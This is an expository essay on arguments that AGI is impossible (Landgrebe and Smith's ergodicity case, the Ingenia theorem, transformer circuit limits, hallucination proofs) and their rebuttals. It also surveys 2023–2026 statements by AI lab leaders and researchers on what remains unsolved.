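They add that faster hardware would not help, because the model would still be missing. They are strict materialists, so they do not claim that the mind contains anything non-physical.

Their book compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Pennachin and Goertzel had rejected that comparison in 2007, arguing that known physical laws strongly imply that perpetual motion is impossible, whereas AGI appears possible according to all known science. They called AGI "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one.

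### What ergodicity means

The formal part of the argument is the claim that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average for one case over a long time equals the average over all possible cases. If X(t) is the measured quantity and E[X] is its average over all cases, this means

lim_{T→∞} (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

Someone who throws a fair die thousands of times will average about 3.5, and so will thousands of people who each throw it once. Because the two averages match, the process is ergodic. Now suppose that half the people in a crowd have a two-headed coin and the other half have a two-tailed coin. Half of all the throws come up heads, but each person gets either all heads or all tails, however long they continue, so this process is not ergodic. The two kinds of coin divide the system's possible states into separate regions, each with a positive probability,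 that it can never leave. An equivalent definition is that a system is ergodic if its states do not divide in this way.

Landgrebe and Smith take their main example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which suggests growth of 5 percent per round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the growth factor per round is √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a decline of about 5 percent. For players who start with one dollar, there are four equally likely results after two rounds:

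| Rounds | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| Win, win | $2.25 |
| Win, loss | $0.90 |
| Loss, win | $0.90 |
| Loss, loss | $0.36 |

The average is about $1.10, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $131 because a few players have become very rich. The median player has half a cent, and only about 14 percent of players are ahead.

Anyone who relied on the average would badly misjudge what happens to one player. Yet the gamble is easy to model, and the model gives the probability of every result. The averages even agree if they are taken of the logarithm of the growth factor, which averages −0.053 per round both for one player over time and for all players in a single round.

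Non-ergodic also doesn't mean unpredictable. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair coin, although the process is ergodic. The two-headed and two-tailed coins are not ergodic, but one throw reveals all the later ones. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems. A lack of ergodicity does not by itself prevent anyone from modelling those systems, so Landgrebe and Smith's case depends on the systems' other properties.

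### Shifting data

They use the idea mainly against machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

where f(x_i) is the program's answer to example i, y_i is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for the difference. Statistical theory can guarantee a similar error on new examples, but only if they come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep generating situations outside any earlier distribution. They conclude that nobody can collect an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

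*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes models that answered new examples from the training distribution perfectly but did no better than chance on examples from a different one. The researchers had not chosen the second distribution to trick the models. The paper argues that general intelligence requires exact learning, which means being right on every input instead of on most of a typical sample. It also describes attempts to reduce such failures by changing the training data or the learning method.

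However, learning can still succeed without a guarantee. Whether a program can cope with a change depends on what changes and what stays the same. Suppose many people each repeatedly throw a coin that has either two heads or two tails. A program trained on their throws can learn that each person's later throws will match the first. This rule also works for people the program has never encountered, because the rule stays the same even though the results differ from person to person.

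A partial model of a complex system can still make useful predictions. In 2026, Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko published a paper on when learning from data about a changing system succeeds and when it fails. According to the University of Cambridge, their algorithm found hidden patterns in how ice is declining and outperformed leading AI models while running on a standard laptop. Ice is part of the climate, which is a complex system by most definitions.

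### The universal approximation theorem

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorem, the 1989 result that a neural network with one middle layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Such a network computes

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b),

where A, b and C contain adjustable weights and σ is a fixed continuous function, but not a polynomial, that each middle unit applies to its input.

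The theorem is easiest to understand with one input. Two units that switch on sharply at different points can be combined into a bump, which is 1 on a short interval and 0 elsewhere. Adding bumps of suitable heights can approximate any continuous curve. Ten bumps can match y = x² between 0 and 1 to within about 0.1, and a hundred can match it to within about 0.01. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, a large enough network could represent it.

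Landgrebe and Smith answer, correctly, that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. It also does not guarantee a network of practical size. With ten intervals for each input, the bump method would need 10^100 bumps for a function of 100 inputs.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem covers only a fixed function on a bounded region, while people's behaviour shifts with circumstances. But the circumstances can be part of the input, such as the time of day when someone asks whether a shop is open. The same answer applies to Bui's complaint that networks are static. In practice, a network can take in only a limited amount of context, and some of what matters may never reach it. Landgrebe and Smith themselves conclude that what a network can represent is not the bottleneck.

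### Their answer to the argument from physics

The other reply is the argument from physics, that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. This argument rests on Deutsch's principle, which Landgrebe and Smith do not think modern physics supports. They also argue that a simulation needs the equations that govern a particular brain and the brain's exact initial state, and that nobody can obtain either. The brain contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings.

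Nobody is likely to measure all those particles, but their number does not settle the question. If the finer details turn out not to matter, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would require tracking only about 10^15 connections, a hundred billion times fewer than the number of particles.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one of the brain's possible histories and would not predict an open environment. That may be true, but a person also lives through only one history and cannot predict the world in general. A simulated person that could work as competently as a real one would be an AGI.

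### Whether AGI needs a model of a person

William Rapaport, a computer scientist who worked at the same university as Smith, reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He attacks the assumption that engineers must copy the human mind. He distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means also copying the internal steps. A calculator can give the same answer as a schoolchild without working the way the child does. Rapaport writes that most AI researchers want only simulation. He adds that there is no generic brain to copy, so an emulation would have to copy a particular person, whereas an AGI would only have to fall within the range of human ability.

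Rapaport also objects to Landgrebe and Smith's standard for an adequate model. They write in their book that inexact predictions are not good enough for a machine that replaces people at complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers do not meet that standard. Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. He quotes Brian Cantwell Smith, the philosopher who had criticised Cyc, on why every model must leave things out. A mind that ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed by detail to act.

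Finally, Rapaport finds two meanings of "cannot" in the book. Landgrebe and Smith claim that modelling a complex system is impossible for mathematical reasons, and give the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility. But they offer no comparable proof, only the evidence that no existing kind of mathematics is adequate. They accept that mathematicians will invent new kinds of models, but believe that a model adequate for complex systems would take an even greater advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. At most, then, Landgrebe and Smith identify a conceptual obstacle, though they present it as a mathematical one.

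The book also treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout a conversation. ChatGPT appeared a few months later and made this claim testable. By July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably gave such responses, although he denied that it understood them. Chatbots still make mistakes in conversation, but developers clearly did collect enough data to train networks that converse well. Landgrebe and Smith had inferred from the complexity of language that no sample could be adequate, and the failure of their claim is a reason to distrust that method.

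### Whether the argument would rule out human learning

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they say the human brain has this ability. But people also learn from a limited sample of the past and then face situations that differ from it. If such differences made useful generalisation impossible for every learner, children could not learn.

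The argument therefore needs a relevant difference between brains and computers. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they cannot appeal to a non-physical mind. They also do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew the equations and the starting state. Their remaining claim is that nobody can obtain such a model. Yet brains evolved without anyone modelling one first, and training produces networks that work in ways their developers cannot fully describe. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such networks are partial models of people, good enough for mostly correct syntax, but deny that any model can cover everything a person does. That is a prediction about how far training can go, and the brain's complexity does not show whether it is correct.

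Landgrebe and Smith propose a test. If researchers constantly renew their benchmarks and keep the questions out of the training data, they expect machines to fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this prediction is already wrong, because most long sentences that users type have never appeared before and models still respond sensibly. A fairer test would use unfamiliar kinds of problems. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the flaws they find in existing benchmarks do not prove their thesis.

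### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024) accepts that cognition may be a form of computation, but claims to prove that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in a feasible amount of time. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her five colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

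They call her task AI-by-Learning. A situation is a string of n binary digits, and a behaviour is a string of fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and behaviours. She must find a program A, no longer than a limit K, such that

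Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the required improvement over it. The improvement may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer may also fail most of the time, since she only has to find such a program with a probability δ(n) that meets the same condition.

Suppose that there are 1,024 possible behaviours, 16 of which are human-like in each situation. Random guessing succeeds 1.56 percent of the time. If n is 100 and the program must beat guessing by 1/n², it has to succeed only about 1.57 percent of the time. According to the Ingenia theorem, even this modest task is intractable.

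The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that each consist of n binary digits and a label of 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** an efficient program of at most k digits predicts every label correctly.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k digits is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

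The second term in the Chance case quickly becomes negligible as n grows. If δ is 0.5, it is about 0.001 when n is 100 and about 10^-30 when n is 10,000. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, although they look very different, assuming that no fast method solves NP-complete problems, even using random choices.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

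1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give its examples to M as if the digits were situations and the labels were behaviours.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer "Perfect". Otherwise, answer "Chance".
5. In the Perfect case, a good program exists, so M will very probably find one that beats chance. In the Chance case, there is none to find.
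6. M would therefore provide a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes from its intractability result that existing AI systems are "at best decoys", which must differ from people in exponentially many situations however much they improve. It also says the result makes it astronomically unlikely that anyone will build a human-like system within the next few decades. The paper extends this conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, and it rejects the idea of building a mind one ability at a time. Engineers who could build all the parts and combine them quickly would have a fast solution to the whole problem, which the result rules out.

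### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, finds a gap at step 2 of the proof. D starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof then gives M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those examples. The contradiction follows only if M works on every such distribution, and a machine can be human-like without being able to learn all of them.

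Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with image recognition. The proof puts no mathematical conditions on D that are specific to people, so the same reasoning would show that learning to classify the ImageNet photographs is intractable, though neural networks have done it since 2012. It would also show that a computer cannot feasibly learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

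Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and people rarely produce random strings of words. In other distributions, the labels might come from a cryptographic function designed to hide any pattern. Anyone with the function can produce examples quickly, but a learner who sees only the examples cannot feasibly recover the rule. Guerzhoy compares the proof to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to an NP-complete class, without checking whether that puzzle is an easy one.

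Van Rooij and colleagues argued that the real problem must be even harder than the one they analyzed, because they gave their hypothetical engineer perfect data and a very low target. But they also required her method to work on every distribution, which makes the task harder, so their result does not set a lower limit on the difficulty of learning from people.

Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, provides a rough check on the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues, which concerns beating chance by a tiny margin. The model chose each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so a random guess would match the next token of a human text about 0.003 percent of the time. Its average loss implies that tokens drawn from its predictions would match at least 14 percent of the time. Chinchilla therefore beat chance on human text by much more than a tiny margin, two years before van Rooij and colleagues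 published their theorem. The situations were not small either, since the model could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, or some 30,000 binary digits. Predicting text is still far less than human cognition, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that careful tests often reveal errors that humans would not make.

Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. To repair the proof, he argues, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that the distribution of human behaviour is itself hard to learn. They might start from the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results look random. But people do long calculations on paper, and if the training data include the intermediate steps, the algorithm may become easy to learn. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive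 bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolution, for example, gives vision networks a bias that suits natural images. Nobody has shown whether any bias suits human behaviour as a whole.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) classifies sceptical arguments by whether they imply that language is uncomputable, intractable, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what a language model can represent, or not a matter of computation at all. A surprising number are about learning. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is one of these, because they concede that networks can represent a great deal and deny only that anyone can obtain the right model.

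In the same paper, Guerzhoy asks how human beings came to exist if producing them is intractable. He argues that a materialist would have to believe either that NP-complete problems have fast solutions or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This doesn't follow, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of a problem, and one success at one size doesn't rule out very rapid growth. Evolution also did not have to produce human beings in particular, whereas Dr Ingenia has to match human behaviour. But the builders of an AGI don't have to match it either, since AGI means human-level competence, which doesn't require making human mistakes in arithmetic.

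### A valid theorem about transformers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which run one after another, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. It therefore takes the same number of successive steps for a question of ten words as for one of ten thousand. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this limits a transformer that answers in a single pass to a class of problems called TC⁰. They assume that the number of digits kept for each internal value grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

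TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of components, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Such circuits can multiply numbers and sort lists, but most theorists believe they cannot do some tasks that are easy to do step by step.

One example is tracking the order of five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. A person can remember the current order and update it after each move. A parallel machine can save time by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 rearrangements and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows with the number of rearrangements, but the number of layers is fixed. Nobody has ruled out a cleverer method that uses a fixed number of rounds. However, David Barrington showed in the 1980s that such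 a method would also work for a large class of problems that seem to need more rounds.

Developers can avoid this limit without changing the layers. They let the model write intermediate steps before its answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the number of successive steps grows with the amount the model writes. In the cup problem, it can write down the new order after each rearrangement. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for an input of length n:

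| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Every yes-or-no task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cup problem |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For the last two rows, they assume a small change to how the network rescales its internal values. Their proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. Each token records the symbol written, the direction of movement and the machine's new state for one step. To take the next step, the transformer uses the recorded moves to work out which square of the tape the machine has reached, then looks back for the last token that recorded a symbol written there. A calculation of 1,000 steps takes about 1,000 tokens.

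Zhiyuan Li and colleagues obtained similar theoretical results in 2024 and also trained small transformers on problems of this kind. Networks with few layers did badly at combining rearrangements of five objects when they had to answer immediately, and much better when they wrote out the steps.

The theorem about single passes is still valid, but it doesn't apply to models that write out their steps, just as Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold for perceptrons but not for later designs. This time, researchers were already asking models to write out their steps in early 2022, months before Merrill and Sabharwal first released their proof. In 2025 the two showed another way around the limit. A transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so a much longer input needs only a few more layers.

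These positive results, like the universal approximation theorem, do not guarantee that training will find suitable weights. Some problems also need so many intermediate tokens that generating them all would take too much computation. Intermediate steps do not make NP-complete problems easy, though people have no fast and exact methods for those either.

### Proofs that models must hallucinate

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In 2024, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof that this is inevitable for every LLM. It uses the same kind of reasoning as the proof about halting programs:

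1. List all the models under consideration as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and list all possible questions as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on.
2. Define the correct answer to q₁ as something other than M₁'s answer.
3. Define the correct answer to q₂ as something that neither M₁ nor M₂ answers, and continue in the same way.
4. M₁ is then wrong about every question, M₂ about every question from q₂ onwards, and each later model about infinitely many questions.

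The proof assumes that a model must always give an answer, and it counts any difference from the correct answer as a hallucination. It also defines the correct answers after the models are fixed, so that they differ from the models' outputs. It shows that no model can be right about every possible subject, but it doesn't show that models must often be wrong about history or medicine. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that, with enough good training data, hallucinations can be inevitable in this sense and still be so rare that they hardly matter.

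In 2024, Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a result closer to practice. It applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and to calibrated models, meaning that statements they produce with a given probability are true about that often. Suppose a training text states people's birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those statements concern a birthday mentioned only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20 percent of further statements from the same source would concern birthdays the text never mentions. A calibrated model must therefore produce statements about unmentioned birthdays at roughly the same rate. Nothing in the text distinguishes the right date from the other 364, so almost all of those statements will be false.

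The proof does not apply to a model that can decline to answer. In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues pointed out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions correctly, reply "I don't know" to all others, and never hallucinate. They argue that hallucinations persist partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer cost three points, a model with probability p of being right would expect

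p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. It would gain by answering only if p were above 75 percent.

Declining to answer does not remove the problem entirely, because a model that declined every hard question would not match people across most tasks. But people also misremember birthdays and answer questions they should have declined. An AGI would have to make mistakes no more often than people do, and none of these proofs shows that a machine must make more.

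## 2023 to 2026: what laboratories and researchers say is left to do

The people who build the largest models argue about which problems remain and whether anyone knows how to solve them, but they seldom discuss impossibility proofs. News reports tend to simplify their answers, and at least one version of the engineering claim seems to have begun as a journalist's paraphrase.

### From "known unknowns" to "purely an engineering problem"

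In November 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator published *How To Build The Future* (2024), an interview with its former president, Sam Altman. According to the machine-made transcript, Altman said that building AGI would still take a huge amount of work and that there were "some known unknowns", but that "we basically know what to go do". Later that month Robb (2024) wrote in the eWeek article *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us* that Altman expected AGI by 2025 and thought getting there was "purely an engineering problem".

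The phrase "engineering problem" does not appear in the transcript. The date also has a weak basis, since the interviewer asked Altman what he was excited about in 2025, and he mentioned AGI and then the child he hoped to have.

Robb's paraphrase also left out the unknowns, although the engineering claim depends on what they are. Before backpropagation, how to train multilayer networks was both a known unknown and a conceptual obstacle. Altman told Y Combinator that his company "could be missing something". He had also expected that systems that could do a scientist's work would need "medium-sized or larger new ideas", though some recent demonstrations had made him less sure.

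Altman may also have used the phrase in 2023. According to the newsletter Project Flux, which does not quote him directly, he called AGI a scientific problem and superintelligence (a system well beyond human ability) an engineering problem. If this account is right, his classification of AGI was the opposite of the one Robb attributed to him a year later.

### How Altman's account changed

In 2023 Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models were part of the way to AGI. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* quotes him as saying that developers would have to extend the models in ways "we're still missing ideas for" before they could discover fundamental new science. That November he told students at Cambridge, "I think we need another breakthrough." He reasoned, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*, that a system trained to copy human text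 would not go on to discover new physics. He said this ability might emerge if developers pushed language models extremely far, but he did not expect it within reasonable limits.

Two critics took the remark as a concession but interpreted it differently. Gary Marcus thought Altman was admitting that deep learning was hitting a wall. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it showed diminishing returns only for language models that predict one word after another, and he still regarded deep learning as the right foundation.

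By September 2024 Altman was writing that "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems", as Windows Central quoted him. In a January 2025 post he went further and claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". TIME notes that OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition without discovering new physics, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

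In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason through a problem before answering, and Altman told Y Combinator that it had brought the company to the second of five levels on the way to AGI. He may have seen it as the breakthrough he had asked for. If so, the breakthrough came partly from a new training method, which counts against anyone who thought in 2023 that only more hardware was needed.

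Two weeks after Altman's post, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported his attempt to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, described the situation differently from Altman's post, writing at the time that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that the "least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that most of the path ahead "is now lit". He expected the scientific insights behind existing models to take the company very far, but he also expected further insights, which those models would help find. Late that year he called the memory of AI systems "still very crude, very early", according to Newswav's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough*.

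Sam Altman's most informative statement came in a Forbes profile, where he said that OpenAI had basically built AGI, or come very close. A few days later he said he had meant this spiritually, and that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably no big one, as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Breakthroughs of any size require ideas that nobody has yet, so he was predicting further discoveries, which is a weaker claim than saying that only engineering remains.

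### What other people in the laboratories expect

Greg Brockman said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" in believing that AGI had arrived or was close. According to R&D World, he argued that a better base model makes every later stage of training easier, because it makes fewer mistakes when it tries things out and learns from the results. He also said that new releases had gone from handling about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent, and described a physicist who gave a model a problem he had worked on for some time and received a solution twelve hours later.

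These are reasons to expect further progress, but Brockman's percentage isn't measured on any defined scale. Herbert Roitblat had already cited a higher public estimate, from 2025, that developers had achieved 88 percent of the capabilities AGI needs, and he found little justification for such figures.

Brockman agrees that existing models are "jagged": superhuman at some tasks but unable to do others that people find easy. He expects the weakest results to improve until a model can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Further training may well remove the failures one by one if they are unrelated, but if many of them come from a single missing ability, it might leave all of those in place.

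Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a stricter standard, a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. In October 2026, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected one within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. In the same interview he said he saw no "insurmountable obstacles" to curing cancer with AI.

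Hassabis expects AGI soon, but his forecast does not rest on the engineering claim. In a Google DeepMind podcast, he bet that AGI would need both larger models and new ideas. He also said that nobody had found anything non-computable in the universe, and agreed when the presenter added "so far". That observation bears only on whether AGI is possible.

In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the new DeepMind Institute, DeepMind researcher Genewein (2026) discusses four routes from AGI to superintelligence, including larger models and new technical paradigms. According to a Russian summary, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), he lists continuing limits in learning over time, modelling the world, making decisions and inventing new concepts, and says researchers disagree on whether existing designs can overcome them.

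According to Genewein's figures in the summary, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, and training algorithms have become three to six times as efficient each year. Together these rates would make a given result 4.5 to 9 times cheaper every year. He suggests that a task costing a billion dollars today might cost a thousand dollars in ten years, which would require costs to fall only fourfold each year. Most of this trend comes from better algorithms, which depend on research, so the forecast assumes a steady supply of new ideas as well as cheaper computing.

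A longer DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), describes human-level AGI as a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. It calls the far end of the scale, "Universal AI", theoretically well understood. Marcus Hutter's theory of Universal AI defines a perfect agent that nobody can run.

### Whether models can keep learning

Continual learning is the clearest case where optimists and sceptics agree on the problem but not the remedy. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it does not learn from its work as an employee does. Further training on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

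A network with two weights can show the cause. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1, 1). A trainer then teaches it to give 3 for (1, 0), using that example alone. Because the second input is 0, only w₁ changes, and it rises to 3. The network now gives 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. Training on both examples together would have found weights of 3 and −1, which give both right answers. Large networks have the same problem, and retraining them on everything each time a user corrects a mistake would be far too expensive.

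In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that developers would not solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August that his company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that the problem would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Outsiders cannot assess these statements until a company publishes its method or releases a system that learns on the job.

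Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an existing algorithm, continual backprop, which regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units. Sutton's group had published it as a cure for a related fault, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton also says that language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, so he does not think continual learning is the only thing they lack.

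### Whether something else is missing

Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He says that now that the models are so big, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His view carries some weight because his network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, which did much to convince researchers that scale works.

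Sceptics of scaling often point out how little experience people need to learn a skill. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the writer recalls learning to drive in about 50 hours, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a teenager has spent years seeing and moving before the first lesson. But nobody has fully explained how people learn so much from so little experience.

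LeCun proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which compresses a scene into a summary and predicts the next summary. The summary leaves out details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, which a program that predicts video pixel by pixel must guess. A second part of the system would act and learn from the consequences, and could use the predictions to try out actions internally before choosing one. A robot controlled by Meta's V-JEPA 2 has moved objects that it had not seen in training. LeCun left Meta to pursue these ideas at his start-up, AMI Labs. The robot's success shows that the approach can work on short physical tasks, but it does not show that language models must fail at longer ones. Transformer concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that language models might reach AGI before any alternative does.

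Tom Zahavy of DeepMind argues that the missing ability is scientific invention. In a paper described in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction derives conclusions from fixed rules, induction finds patterns in data, and abduction proposes a cause for something surprising. He grants that language models can do the first two and can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does, but denies that they can invent an explanation for which no words exist yet.

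Zahavy's main example is Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. Models learn by reducing the difference between predictions and observations, but in 1907 Isaac Newton's theory already fitted almost every observation. An undiscovered planet seemed enough to explain the one known discrepancy, which was in Mercury's orbit. Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce errors would have had no reason to rethink space and time.

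Einstein did have an error to correct, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity does not allow that. A program could search for contradictions between theories as well as between theories and data. Zahavy is probably right that training on prediction alone gives no direct reward for finding them. But very few people have ever made a discovery like Einstein's, and a machine could match human competence across most cognitive tasks without making one.

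### Known faults without known cures

Marcus replied to Altman's January 2025 post within a day, in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem. I don't*. His main complaint was that developers had no "principled" solution to problems he had described for years, some since 1998. One is distribution shift, in which a model that answers familiar questions well fails on slightly different ones. He cited a study in which o1's score on university competition problems fell by 30 percent after researchers changed details such as the names of variables. Another is that models lack reliable, database-like records, which he says is why they invent facts. He added that he was not completely certain AGI was out of sight.

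The o1 figure is for a model that its developers replaced long ago. The argument about principles is less dated, but AGI doesn't require a principled solution, since engineers often reduce a fault to a tolerable level without a theory of it.

Roitblat argues that people still do the hardest part of the work by choosing the problem, the network design, the training text and the measure of success. The machine then adjusts numbers to improve its score. In his view, a generally intelligent machine would have to turn a vague problem into a well-defined one by itself.

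His example asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A program could try every arrangement, but a person may notice that each domino covers one black square and one red. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the remaining board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. The same reasoning works for larger boards, where trying every arrangement would take far longer.

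Roitblat wrote in 2025 that models could report such insights from their training text but could not produce new ones. Mathematicians and scientists can test this by giving a model a problem that nobody has solved, as Brockman's physicist did. But he also holds that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. By that rule, even a long series of solved problems would not refute Roitblat. The series would be enough for judging whether a machine is AGI, because AGI concerns what a machine can do.

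Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares many of the sceptics' criticisms and much of the optimists' confidence, and mainly disputes when AGI will arrive. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he put it about a decade away because models lacked continual learning and could not yet use computers well, among other weaknesses. He described these problems as difficult but tractable.

### Building around the model

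Another group thinks the remaining engineering lies mostly outside the model. The software developer Vinci Rufus argued in 2025 that AGI is an engineering problem rather than a problem of training models. He thought gains from larger models were shrinking, and that developers should combine existing models with memory, specialised components and conventional programs that always behave the same way.

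Y Combinator's interviewer told Altman about a start-up that, at a programming contest, connected o1 to software for designing mechanical parts. The model proposed a wing shape and revised it after the software tested it. The first version would not have flown, but the last had competitive lift. This and other demonstrations made Altman think current models could innovate more than he had expected.

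A harness can help so much partly because it can check the model's work. If a task has 100 steps, a model gets each right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the model succeeds in about 37 percent of attempts (0.99^100). If the harness catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the success rate per step rises to 99.9 percent and the rate for the whole task rises to about 90 percent, with no change to the model. This works only where something can recognise a mistake, which is easy for a wing design tested in a simulator and much harder for a business plan.

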